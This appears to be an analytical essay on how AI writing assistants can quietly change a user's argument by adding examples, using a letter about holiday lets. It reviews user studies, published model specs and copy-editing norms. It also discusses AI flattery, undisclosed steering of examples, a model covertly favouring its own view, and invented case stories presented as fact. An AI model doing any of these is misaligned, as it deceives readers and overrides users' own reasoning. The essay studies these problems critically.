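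Röttger and colleagues repeated the writing task with 669 new people to test whether writers had simply been unaware of the changes they disliked. Before editing and again before choosing a version, some saw a pop-up that warned that AI tends to make opinions seem more extreme and less open to change, said that it tends to make writing clearer and more relevant, or did both. No message significantly changed how often people edited the AI paragraph or preferred it. Without a message, they edited it 23.1% of the time and preferred it 57.8% of the time. Each message went to fewer than 200 people, so the study could have missed a modest effect, but most writers didn't reject the AI version after reading the warning.

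Röttger and colleagues conclude that ignorance is an unlikely explanation, and another of their experiments supports the idea of a trade. When they selected AI paragraphs that would make the writer seem less extreme, they cut that distortion by more than half, but the share of writers who preferred the AI version fell from 58.9% to 48.8%. The selected paragraphs also made writers seem less clear and less confident than ordinary AI paragraphs did, so the qualities writers liked apparently came with the unwanted effect of seeming more extreme.

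That explains why a general warning might fail, but it doesn't show that writers knowingly accepted the change in their own paragraphs. The pop-up described what AI tends to do, and writers had to judge whether it had happened this time. A shift of a few points in how extreme someone seems is an average over thousands of readers' ratings, and a writer can't see it by rereading one paragraph. A writer could believe the warning and still think their own paragraph was fine. Readers had no part in that decision, and the writer's consent doesn't make readers' impressions any more accurate.

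It is even harder to argue that users gave informed consent to a changed reason, because none of the messages mentioned one. A user may be happy for an assistant to make them sound more confident about limiting holiday lets without agreeing to argue about evictions. A fairer test would show the writer the specific change, for example, "Your draft objected to losing neighbours, but this version objects to evictions." A writer who read that and still chose the new version would at least know which argument they were endorsing.

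## Which safeguards have been tested

General warnings that an assistant is biased or that AI distorts opinions seem to do little for people who write with AI. Researchers have also tried changing what users must do before they accept a suggestion, or what they see while they write. These trials mostly measured how many errors users accepted, how much AI text they kept, or whether the result felt like their own. None measured whether users would notice when an accurate, relevant example changed their reason, so applying the results to the letter about holiday lets takes some guesswork.

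### A written reason for each decision

Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026), in *Think Before You Accept*, tested whether students would choose more carefully among AI-suggested revisions if they had to explain each choice. Students on a university data science course had 20 minutes to draft a research proposal. GPT-4.1 then suggested eight revisions to each draft, four sound and four deliberately flawed. The flawed ones offered a false or misapplied theory with invented references, an irrelevant data source, an illogical reading of the possible results, and a structure that didn't suit a proposal. In the main comparison, 65 students only accepted or rejected each suggestion, while 64 also had to write a brief reason for each decision.

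Students who had to give reasons accepted 41% of the flawed suggestions, compared with 65% for those who only had to click. They accepted slightly more of the sound ones (86% against 81%), though that difference could be due to chance. Requiring reasons therefore made students more selective without discouraging them from accepting AI suggestions in general.

Making students decide on each suggestion separately apparently did little to stop them from accepting all eight. Of those who clicked through the suggestions one at a time, 31% accepted them all, compared with 32% in a third group that could accept the whole list at once. Among students who gave reasons, 16% accepted all eight, although the difference from the clicking group narrowly missed significance.

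The drawback was that decisions took longer. Among students who didn't accept every suggestion, the median time for all eight decisions was 297 seconds with reasons and 121 seconds without, or about 37 and 15 seconds per suggestion.

Many of the reasons were superficial. Students accepted flawed suggestions with comments such as "worth adding" or "extra evidence always nice", and some pasted the same few words into several boxes. Some also rejected flawed suggestions for the wrong reasons. Only 14 students who rejected the false theory mentioned that it was factually wrong. Another 18 objected solely because it contradicted their hypothesis or was irrelevant to it. "Why would I propose evidence that goes against that?" one asked. A student who checks only whether a suggestion supports their side would have no reason to reject the eviction story, because it supports limits on holiday lets.

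Tao and colleagues can't tell whether writing the reasons helped or the extra time did. Asking students for a reason may also hint that something is wrong, though that alone should have made them warier of the sound suggestions too. Half the suggestions were flawed, far more than a current model would normally produce, so the acceptance rates themselves are a poor guide to everyday use.

All the flaws tested were errors, which is the larger problem in applying the result to borrowed examples. A believable story about an eviction, offered to someone who wants limits on holiday lets, would probably have counted as a sound suggestion, and the requirement didn't reduce acceptance of sound suggestions.

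### Working alone first

Users could also do some of the thinking before using the assistant. Qin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Timing Matters* with a task close to asking for an example. Sixty people had to support an assigned claim, either that excessive daytime sleepiness raises the risk of some health conditions or that urine can make a jellyfish sting worse. Half could use GPT-4 from the start, while the rest first had to write at least three ideas of their own.

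People who started alone produced ideas that shared less wording with the model's ideas, scoring 0.65 on the study's index against 0.90. They also felt more ownership (4.99 out of 7, against 3.97). One participant who had the model from the start said, "I didn't feel like I was writing the essay at all." Starting alone took longer, an average of 711 seconds against 575.

Some of the gap in similarity comes from the design. People who started alone submitted 5.6 ideas on average and wrote at least three before seeing any model output. Those early ideas would lower the group's score even if the model influenced the later ones just as strongly. The index also combines each idea's similarity to every idea the model gave that person, so it tends to rise when someone asks the model for more ideas. A fairer comparison would use only ideas people wrote after both groups had the model.

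Working alone first gives the user some ideas that can't have come from the assistant, but it may not protect what they write afterwards. In the research on anchoring, people moved towards a model's answer even after making their own guess.

### Outlines and comments instead of finished text

An assistant can also leave more of the writing to the user. In *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, Welzel and Vincent (2026) had 47 people read a short story by O. Henry and complete two tasks, one with an AI suggestion and one without. One task was to analyse a character's decision, and the suggestion for it was a finished paragraph. The other was to retell the last scene from another character's point of view, and the suggestion was an outline with five headings and a suggested focus. The researchers measured how closely each text resembled the suggestion for its task, and compared people who had seen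 the suggestion with people who hadn't.

People who saw the finished paragraph used more of its vocabulary than the baseline group did (0.128 against 0.104, where 1 means identical vocabulary). Their texts were also closer to it in grammatical structure and sentiment. The outline significantly affected only sentiment, and its vocabulary scores were almost the same with and without AI (0.087 and 0.082).

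This doesn't show that outlines are safer, because the two formats came with different tasks, and people may borrow less when they write fiction. An outline also contains few words to borrow, but Welzel and Vincent caution that people can adopt an assistant's ideas in either format. Although roughly half the participants saw each format, 22 said they had used the outline and only 15 the finished paragraph. Neither format significantly changed how long the tasks took, but people with the outline reported more effort than people who wrote the scene without help.

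Another way to avoid handing over finished text is to put comments in the margin. *AnchoredAI* (Lou, Crowley and colleagues, 2025) asked 22 students to revise sample essays with feedback from GPT-4o, given either in a chat window or as comments attached to particular passages. When the task was to fix grammar, word choice and style, students changed 22.5% of the essay with the chat and 6.8% with the comments. One student said of the chat, "I kind of just copy-pasted the whole revised essay."

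The share of the essay that changed didn't differ significantly for revisions to argument and organisation. Adding an example is closer to this kind of revision, so comments might not limit how much it changes an essay. Students felt more in control with comments, but their ratings of mental demand rose from 52 to 81 out of 100. They were revising strangers' essays, so the study didn't test whether comments help writers keep their own reasons.

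### Making the assistant's influence visible

Welzel and Vincent also built an editor with bars that show, as the user types, how closely a draft resembles AI text the user has pasted into a side panel. Four university students tried it while thinking aloud. One saw a bar jump after pasting in some text, and another tried to push the bars "lower, like down, down". A third decided from the display that they had room to rely on the AI more. With four people and no comparison group, the study shows how people might use such a display but not whether it improves their writing.

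Even a display that worked as intended could encourage users to reword the assistant's text, since that is the easiest way to lower the bars. Rewording leaves the assistant's example in place, and it resembles the kind of work that made people in Perfect and Stark's experiments more likely to claim someone else's idea.

In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026) had 149 Indian and American participants write short pieces, much like those in Agarwal and colleagues' study, with inline suggestions from GPT-4o. Some participants first saw charts of how the model had answered 15 survey questions about values, such as how important family and religion are. AI text made up 24% of this group's essays, compared with 36% for participants who saw no charts. The group that saw the charts also included specific or personal details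 in 60% of their essays, compared with 39% for the others. Such details had tended to disappear from AI-assisted writing.

Two other groups answered the same questions about themselves before seeing the charts, and one of those groups also saw its own answers beside the model's. Neither group relied on AI significantly less than people who saw no charts. Gao and colleagues had expected the comparison to help most, so the one positive result needs repeating. Their test also treats each person's two essays as the work of different people, which probably overstates the certainty. The charts take users very little effort, but they describe the assistant in general, so users can't rely on them to find a particular sentence that changes an argument.

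Marking AI text could, in principle, help users remember where it came from. *Who Owns the Text?* tested an editor with 176 people in which suggestions appeared in grey and turned black once the writer accepted them. Writers still felt less ownership than when they wrote an email without AI, by about 0.85 to 1 point out of 7. Every suggestion in the study appeared in grey, so the result doesn't show whether the marking helped. The marking also disappeared once the writer accepted the text, which is when they might start to forget its source.

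Other tools keep a lasting record of where text came from. *Where Do I 'Add the Egg'?* (2025) describes earlier research in which a system that tracked the origin of text increased writers' sense of agency and ownership by encouraging them to consider what the AI had contributed. *Who Asked for This?* (2026) presents a newer system that links each request to the words it changed. Even after several more rounds of editing, a user could see that the AI added the eviction when they asked for a longer draft.

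However, a stronger sense of ownership doesn't mean the argument is still the user's. When the assistant in *Who Owns the Text?* imitated writers' own styles, their sense of ownership rose by 0.43 points, but they also took about five percentage points more of their text from the AI. An AI-written eviction story in the user's own voice might be harder to question.

### Proposals without a trial

Bhat and colleagues suggest showing inline suggestions only when the writer already has a clear direction. Suggestions that could change the topic, stance or framing would appear less often and in a sidebar, where the writer could consider them deliberately. Bhat and colleagues did not test this design. In Welzel and Vincent's experiment, the finished paragraph appeared in a separate panel and still influenced people's wording, so moving a suggestion away from the cursor probably isn't enough by itself.

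They also propose offering several options and showing how each would change the surrounding text. This is close to giving the user contrasting examples, but it too is only a proposal, and the options might not contrast. Umarova and colleagues' assistant offered four possible next sentences at a time, and some students still echoed it for long stretches. A model's answers to one question tend to be similar, so a request for three examples might well produce three about eviction. The examples would need to differ in the reason they support. Even then, the user would have more to read, and an example they reject could still influence what they think of next.

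Asking users for their own example would avoid these problems. The nearest evidence comes from tools that get writers to contribute more. The tutor-style questions in Umarova and colleagues' study helped students somewhat, and *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025) found that encouraging people to write longer prompts can make the result feel more like theirs. Neither study tested whether an argument kept its original reason. The drawback of asking is that many people request an example because they can't think of one.

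### Would any of them catch the eviction?

Example A, the eviction, supports the limits the user wants but not the user's reason for wanting them, which was about neighbours. The judgments in this table are predictions based on how each measure works, not test results.

| Measure | What the user would do or see | Would it catch example A? |
|---|---|---|
| Written reason | Explain why the eviction belongs in the letter | Only if the explanation mentions neighbours |
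| Working alone first | Write down reasons or cases before asking | Possibly, if the user then compares the eviction with them |
| Outline | Read a heading such as "a household harmed by lets" | It might leave the choice of case to the user, but "a tenant loses a home" would bring in the same reason |
| Margin comment | See a proposal to add an eviction, attached to the sentence about neighbours | Possibly, because the two reasons are side by side |
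| Similarity display | See how far the letter resembles the AI's text | No, and a reworded eviction would look safer |
| Chart of the AI's values | Learn how the model answers survey questions | Probably not, though the user might write more of the letter alone |
| Marks or a record | See that the eviction came from the assistant | It would show the source, but not the change of reason |
| Contrasting examples | See the eviction, the parties and the committee together | Probably, if each came with the reason it supports |
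| The user's own example | Describe a case from their own street | It would usually keep the eviction from coming up |

Having users work alone before asking for AI help looks less effective here than its trial suggests. The user had already written their reason before asking for help, and the eviction could still change their argument without their noticing. A written reason helps only if something prompts the user to reread it.

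Asking for a written reason could provide that prompt, but the wording of the question matters. If the tool asks why the user wants to keep the example, the user can just answer "it's a powerful story". Tao and colleagues recommend adding more specific questions about what to check. For this letter, the question might be, "How does an eviction show that neighbours no longer know each other?" Some users would realise that it doesn't and look for another case. Others might answer that the tenant held the neighbours' spare keys, and would then know which details the story needs.

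## What rules an assistant should follow when it adds an example

It makes sense to ask how an eviction shows that neighbours no longer know each other only if the user's own reason is worth protecting. A user who just wants the city to limit holiday lets might welcome any reason that works. Developers have published relevant rules, though none of the rules described below is specifically about illustrative examples. Copy editors have also had to decide how far they may change somebody else's argument.

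### What the developers have published

OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document last revised on 29 October 2026, describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave. OpenAI's announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, organises the guidance around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI's definition of honesty includes being truthful about what the model does, and that facilitating human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that the model can take a side when asked but should otherwise approach questions objectively. It also shouldn't tell people what it thinks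 they want to hear.

*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's warning against a model that "privately decides" what someone really wants, because it would be substituting its own judgment for theirs. This is the passage closest to the problem of borrowed examples. The model may raise something the user has overlooked, such as the chance that they will regret sending an angry email, but it must not treat its prediction of what they would eventually decide as a decision they have already made. Under this rule, an assistant that considers eviction the more serious harm could mention it, but could not quietly rebuild the letter around it.

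Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the Spec have obvious answers and teach little about difficult cases. The angry email is arguably one of these, since most people can see why waiting might be wise. The eviction story is harder because it looks like the help the user asked for.

An earlier version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) deals with editing more directly. When a user asks the model to translate or reformat a text, the model should change only what the user asked it to change. It should also consider which of its actions depend on assumptions about the user's goals, and ask questions where appropriate. OpenAI has since retired much of its detailed style guidance, but faithfulness to the user's intent still seems to require the same restraint.

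Most of OpenAI's rules are defaults, and in the 2025 version a user can override some of them without saying so. Asking the model to talk like a realistic pirate, for example, implies permission to swear. By the same logic, asking for every argument the assistant can think of invites new reasons, but asking for a spelling check doesn't. OpenAI also commits not to allow its models to be used for manipulation or undermining human autonomy, and users can't override that commitment. It seems aimed at deliberate abuse, though, and an assistant can change a user's reason without anyone intending it.

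*Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026 and uses in training, relies more on character and judgment than on rules. Anthropic asks Claude to interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally and to stay within the scope of the task. On contested political questions, Claude should offer balanced information, avoid loaded terms and generally not volunteer its own opinions. It should also avoid flattering people and help them reason well by their own standards.

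Anthropic's rules on manipulation forbid techniques that bypass a person's rational agency. Under one test in these rules, something has probably gone wrong if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing. This test would catch a hidden agenda but probably not the eviction story, because an assistant could openly tell the user that it had added an eviction "to bring the point to life" without either of them noticing that the point had changed.

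Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave as these documents describe. Microsoft has a comparable document, a 37-page draft code of conduct that will guide its models from 2027, according to *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026). The draft mainly addresses human control of very powerful AI.

### How copy editors handle meaning

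By convention, copy editors correct spelling, grammar and inconsistencies themselves but ask the author about anything that affects the meaning. They attach a short note, called a query, to the passage, and the author decides. Amy Einsohn's *The Copyeditor's Handbook*, a standard American guide, distinguishes light, medium and heavy editing. The editor queries gaps in the logic in a medium edit and may fix them only in a heavy edit. The editor needs to know beforehand which kind of edit the job calls for.

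A copy editor who thought the holiday-lets sentence needed an example would probably ask the author for one instead of writing it. They might put in the margin, "Can you give a case? Is there something neighbours on your street used to do together?" The author still supplies the content, and the wording of the query directs them to their own reason.

The comparison with copy editing is imperfect. A user who asks for a longer letter wants someone to write part of it, which is more a ghostwriter's job than a copy editor's. Authors also usually have days to answer queries, while a user who wants to send a letter tonight may prefer a usable paragraph to three questions. But an assistant can still leave changes of meaning to the user. It can write the paragraph and ask its question in the same reply, or leave a marked gap for a case from the user's own street.

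### Keep the reason fixed, or disclose the change

The strictest policy is to treat the user's claim and reason as fixed and look only for examples that fit them. The best argument for this is that the user will sign the letter and have to defend it. The policy also gives the assistant something definite to check an example against.

But many drafts don't give a reason that the assistant could keep. "The city should limit holiday lets, it's getting ridiculous" is only a claim and a complaint. Even if the user mentions neighbours, they probably haven't said why it matters that neighbours know each other. The reason could be loneliness, safety or having nobody to run the street committee, and the assistant would have to guess. The policy can also preserve a bad argument, and a vivid example can make that argument feel convincing.

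A looser policy lets the assistant add whatever improves the text, provided it discloses what it changed. This suits users who care about the result and don't mind how the text was written. The assistant doesn't need to guess correctly why they asked for help, because they can undo any change they dislike.

A disclosure can be accurate without being useful. "I added an example and improved the flow" would be true of the eviction letter, but a useful note would name both the old reason and the new one. However, an assistant that can write this note has already noticed the mismatch, so it could usually have chosen a more suitable example. Disclosure therefore works better for changes the assistant makes on purpose than for those it doesn't recognise as changes. General warnings did little in the co-writing trials, and the councillor never sees a note left in the chat.

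### Offer a choice, or make a counterargument

The assistant could instead offer contrasting examples and let the user choose. The eviction, the parties and the collapsed committee support the same limits for different reasons. A user who sees all three, each with its reason and likely remedy, may discover what they were trying to say. This would especially help someone whose draft gives no reason.

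Offering three examples to choose from would be less useful to a user who has already given one of their own. They asked for one more and got three, two of which don't fit, and they might simply pick the most moving. The assistant also decides which examples to offer, so the user might never think of one it left out, such as a house whose student tenants leave every June.

The last policy is to challenge the user when a better argument exists. A friend who worked in housing law would probably say that eviction is a stronger ground than neighbourliness, and an assistant that respects the user should say so too. Pradhan and colleagues warn that a model that adopts whatever position the user brings will amplify it, leaving the user more confident without having encountered any new ideas.

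One argument can be better than another in several ways. An argument about eviction may have more legal support and persuade more councillors, yet lead to a remedy that does nothing for the user's street. An assistant that judges arguments by how persuasive they are would still recommend it. When an assistant challenges the user's argument, it should therefore explain what the alternative would gain and lose: "An eviction argument would probably carry more legal weight, but the council might respond with tenant protections instead of a cap." It should do this in the conversation, because a challenge made in the draft would look like any other edit.

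These policies suit different situations, so they conflict less than they seem to. If the user has given a reason, the assistant's example should preserve it by default. If the user has given no reason, or several are possible, the assistant should offer contrasting examples rather than guess which reason the user has in mind. In either situation, it can raise a challenge in a separate comment. The assistant should always say when it has added an example, because doing so takes only one sentence and lets the user check it.

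### The objection that no example is neutral

One might object that it is naive to expect an assistant to keep an argument unchanged, because every example emphasises something. The committee makes neighbourliness look like an organised activity, a shared babysitting rota makes it look like a benefit for parents, and a neighbour who holds spare keys makes it look like a matter of trust. Leaving out the example isn't neutral either, because the councillor may then think of their own, such as noisy parties.

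Camargo (2026), in *The Invisible Editorial Layer*, shows how somebody could exploit this without adding a single false statement. A company that runs an assistant can adjust the model's probabilities as it writes. Applied to whole examples instead of single words, Camargo's formula is

P′(example) ∝ P(example) × exp(λ s(example))

where P is the model's original probability, s is a score for how much the company likes the example, and λ is the strength of the adjustment. Suppose the model would offer the eviction 50% of the time, the parties 30% and the committee 20%. If the company triples the weight of the parties and leaves the others alone, the weights become 0.5, 0.9 and 0.2. Dividing each by their total, 1.6, gives about 31%, 56% and 13%.

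A company that earned money from holiday bookings might want to do this, because noise rules would not limit the number of lets. Every story could be true, and no user would notice anything odd in a single reply. This case is hypothetical, and Camargo presents no evidence that any company steers its examples this way. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) commits the company to optimising for users' benefit and not for revenue.

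Camargo also proves that outside testing alone can't show where a preference comes from. If testers find that an assistant offers the parties 56% of the time, the model may have learned that preference in training, or the company may have added it afterwards. A suitable score can make the two systems' outputs identical. Disclosure has the same limit, because an assistant can tell the user that it added the parties but may have no reliable way to explain why they came up so readily.

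The objection about neutrality is correct, but an assistant can protect a user's reason without being neutral. It only needs to compare the example with what the user wrote. The committee, the rota and the spare keys all have some slant, but each is about neighbours who know one another, unlike the eviction told as a story about a landlord's profit. When several examples fit equally well, the remaining slant is usually small enough to let the user choose.

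### When accurate steering is still wrong

Even if the eviction really happened and every detail in the letter is correct, the assistant may still have wronged the user by adding the eviction. Pradhan and colleagues cite two accounts of why. Milli and colleagues argue that on questions about what ought to happen, the danger is that the model's position displaces the user's, which reduces the user's agency. Hofmann calls it algorithmic paternalism when a system substitutes its own judgment for the user's on questions with no right answer.

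Both accounts distinguish being accurate from having the authority to make a judgment for the user. The number of tenants who lost their homes to holiday lets last year is a question of fact, and if the user has it wrong, the assistant can correct it without taking away anything the user would want to keep. Whether the letter should give more weight to losing a home or to losing one's neighbours is a judgment about values and priorities, and having the facts right doesn't give the assistant a better claim than the user to make it.

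People don't call it paternalism when a friend tells a true story about an eviction and the listener starts to care about evictions, because the friend has offered a reason and the listener has weighed it. An assistant can do the same by saying, "You might also consider tenants who lose their homes." It becomes a problem when the assistant settles the question in the draft without giving the user a fair chance to refuse. Openness isn't always enough, because an assistant that openly suggested evictions again after every refusal would still be trying to wear the user down.

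A user can also let the assistant choose the argument. If someone writes, "I don't care which argument you use, just get the council to cap these lets," it isn't paternalistic for the assistant to choose the eviction. But the user asked for a cap. If the eviction story makes stronger tenancy law the natural response, the assistant has changed what the user is arguing for. It would have to explain why a cap was still necessary or choose another example.

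An assistant helps far more people than a friend does, so its examples can also affect what a council hears overall. If thousands of residents ask similar assistants for help with letters to their council and each gets an eviction story, the council may conclude that residents worry mostly about evictions, though each resident might be content with their own letter. Nobody has shown that this happens, but it would distort what the council learns even if every eviction in the letters was real.

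### Flattery and flattening

An assistant that tries to avoid paternalism may end up agreeing with everything, finding moving examples for whatever the user believes and never mentioning that the committee might have collapsed for some other reason. Pradhan and colleagues cite research in which flattering systems made people less inclined to help others and more dependent on the system. In other work they cite, telling people that a system was flattering them changed their opinion of it but did not reliably reduce its influence. A label such as "this assistant tends to agree with you" may therefore do little good. Stating the best objection to the letter would be more useful.

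An assistant trying to avoid flattery may make the opposite mistake and weaken the user's view. In a letter objecting to holiday lets, it might add that they also bring money to local cafés, replace the committee with "a range of community impacts" and end by calling for a balanced approach, leaving a letter that barely objects to them. Similar changes may have contributed to the neutral essays in Abdulhai and colleagues' experiment.

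Rules about objectivity can encourage flattening if an assistant applies them to the wrong text. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (February 2025), OpenAI says its models should avoid steering users with an agenda and should default to objectivity, while being willing to explore any perspective. That is a sensible standard for an assistant's own answer to "Are holiday lets bad for cities?" But a letter to the council is the user's speech, and the councillor doesn't expect a resident to represent the booking industry as well. The assistant can leave the letter one-sided and put the café owners' case in the chat, where it may help the user prepare a reply. In a school essay that has to discuss both sides, the opposing case belongs in the text.

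### From proofreading to private decisions

How much freedom the assistant has depends on what the user has left open.

| Request | What the user has left open | What the assistant should do about examples |
|---|---|---|
| Proofreading | Spelling, grammar and punctuation | Add none and remove none; raise any mismatch in a separate comment |
| Expansion | Length and detail | Develop the stated reason, with a case that fits it or a gap for the user's own |
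| Brainstorming | The reasons | Offer cases that depend on different reasons, and name the reasons |
| Advocacy | Often the reasons, but not the side | Use the strongest honest case for that side |
| Private deliberation | The conclusion | Give cases that favour different answers, and disclose any view of its own |

When proofreading, an assistant may find that the user's own example contradicts their reason. Suppose the letter complains about lost neighbours, then describes a holiday flat whose owner lives next door and knows everyone. If the user asked only for a grammar check, the assistant should correct the commas and mention the contradiction separately, as a copy editor would, rather than delete the example.

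The rule to keep the user's reason is hardest to follow when the user asks for a longer text, because they want more words and have supplied few. The assistant can lengthen the letter without changing its reason or adding a story. It can spell out what neighbours do for each other, explain why someone visiting for a week can't do the same, or answer the objection that people move away anyway. If the user wants a case, the assistant can ask them for one and offer its own as a fallback.

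When a user is brainstorming, the assistant's worst mistake is to stick too closely to the first reason they mention. The user benefits from reasons they hadn't thought of, including some against limits. The assistant might first ask the user for an idea of their own, but it shouldn't insist.

An assistant helping a user argue for a position should ask before replacing a reason the user has chosen. A student assigned to oppose holiday lets in a debate has no personal reason to protect and wants the strongest case available, so the assistant can switch to an example about evictions. If a resident writes "help me argue for limits because nobody knows their neighbours any more", the assistant should suggest the switch and wait for an answer, because the resident has already chosen a reason.

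Examples carry a different risk when a user is deliberating privately, because they may affect only what the user thinks and does. Suppose someone asks whether to let out their late mother's flat to tourists. A story about a lonely street would push them against it, while one about a family that could finally pay for repairs would push them towards it. The assistant should probably give both, say what it doesn't know about the user's situation, and be open about any recommendation.

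Pradhan and colleagues describe a model, Qwen3.8-27B, that preferred REST to GraphQL (both are ways for programs to exchange data). It wrote a good argument for GraphQL when a user who leaned that way asked for one, but argued for REST when the same kind of user asked for help deciding. Models seldom disclose their own views when they give such help. The industry's standard test for one-sidedness uses only requests for an argument, and all six models in the study pass it. A developer who relied on that test would not see how models respond to requests for advice.

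### Invented people

An invented example is harmless when the reader knows it is invented. If it is presented as fact, it is a lie, even if it fits the user's reason perfectly. A councillor would read "Suppose a tenant moves out and the owner lets the flat to tourists" as a possibility, but would read "Last spring, Margaret, 71, had to leave her flat on Mill Lane" as a report of something that happened. If the assistant made Margaret up, that report is false, however common such evictions may be.

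If the assistant doesn't say it invented Margaret, it may deceive the user, who assumes she came from a local newspaper and then unknowingly deceives the councillor. If the assistant does tell the user, only the councillor is deceived. Anthropic asks Claude to be honest with the people it talks to and counts false impressions from selective framing as deception. It doesn't count persuasive writing the user requested as lying. That exception reasonably covers a one-sided letter, but it doesn't make an invented witness acceptable, because her story might influence the council to spend money or change a rule, and a user who asked for an example didn't necessarily ask for fiction.

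The user also takes a risk they may not know about. A councillor who asks to speak to Margaret will find out that she doesn't exist, and may then doubt everything else in the letter, including what the user saw for themselves. If Mill Lane is a real street, its landlords could come under suspicion.

An assistant should never write an invented case as if it had happened, unless everyone involved understands that the text is fiction, such as a short story or a training exercise. It can use "suppose", leave a gap for the user to fill, or find a real case and cite the source. Hypothetical wording is safer than a disclaimer in the chat because it stays in the text when the user copies it. The assistant should also leave out details such as a name, age or street, which make an invented case sound real. If it combines several real cases into one, the text should say so.

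An example can also make a false general statement harder to notice. Suppose the user writes that most flats on their street are now holiday lets, but has never counted. A story about one of those flats would make the statement seem confirmed. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* mention an August 2026 update to the Model Spec that clarifies how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises. Here, the assistant should ask how many flats are holiday lets before adding an example.

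Real cases raise another difficulty if the assistant remembers earlier conversations, because it might recall that the user's sister was evicted and put her in the letter. Mowshowitz reports that under the new Spec, the model should use such context naturally or silently where possible, without overriding the details of the request or revealing private information. Silent use is fine for preferences such as spelling, but it is a poor way to choose evidence, because the sister may not want a public office to read about her, and her story might replace the reason the user gave.

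### Four questions for the holiday-lets letter

Suppose an assistant expands the user's sentence like this:

> The city should limit short-term holiday lets, because they leave streets without neighbours who know each other. Last year, a landlord evicted a tenant of twenty years to let her flat to tourists.

Four questions are enough to find most of what is wrong with it.

**The example should support the stated reason.** This one doesn't yet, because the second sentence shows a tenant losing her home but not neighbours losing touch. The assistant could replace the eviction or change the details to involve the neighbours, for instance by saying she held their spare keys.

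**Does the example change the remedy or the best objection?** It changes the remedy from a cap to tenant protections, and the best objection from doubts about neighbourliness to a point about tenancy law. Adding the spare keys doesn't solve this, because the example still includes the eviction. The letter needs to make clear that the neighbours would lose her even if she had left by choice.

**Is the example real?** In this case the assistant made it up, so it should cut "last year". If the user knows a real tenant who would agree to appear in the letter, her story would be stronger evidence.

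A user can see that an example was added to a two-sentence text. In a two-page letter they might skim past it, so the assistant should point it out.

The revised version might read:

> The city should limit short-term holiday lets, because they leave streets where neighbours don't know each other. Suppose a tenant who has kept her neighbours' spare keys for twenty years moves away, and the owner starts letting her flat to tourists. Whether she was evicted or chose to leave, her neighbours no longer know the people staying there.

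The assistant could add underneath, "I wrote the second and third sentences, and the tenant is hypothetical. If something like this has happened in your building, you could use that instead."

The new version is open to the same objections as the user's original sentence, so the example hasn't given the user a new position to defend. If the councillor replies that people move away anyway, the user can point out that an ordinary tenant has time to get to know the neighbours, while a guest staying three nights doesn't.

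The four questions don't test whether an example is typical. A real committee that collapsed on the user's street would pass all four, even if no other committee in the city had ever collapsed. The questions also depend on somebody identifying the stated reason correctly. An assistant that misread the reason while choosing the example may misread it again while checking, and the user is usually the better judge of it. Checking one example takes less than a minute, but a report may contain 30, and then it makes sense to start with the examples that are a claim's only support.
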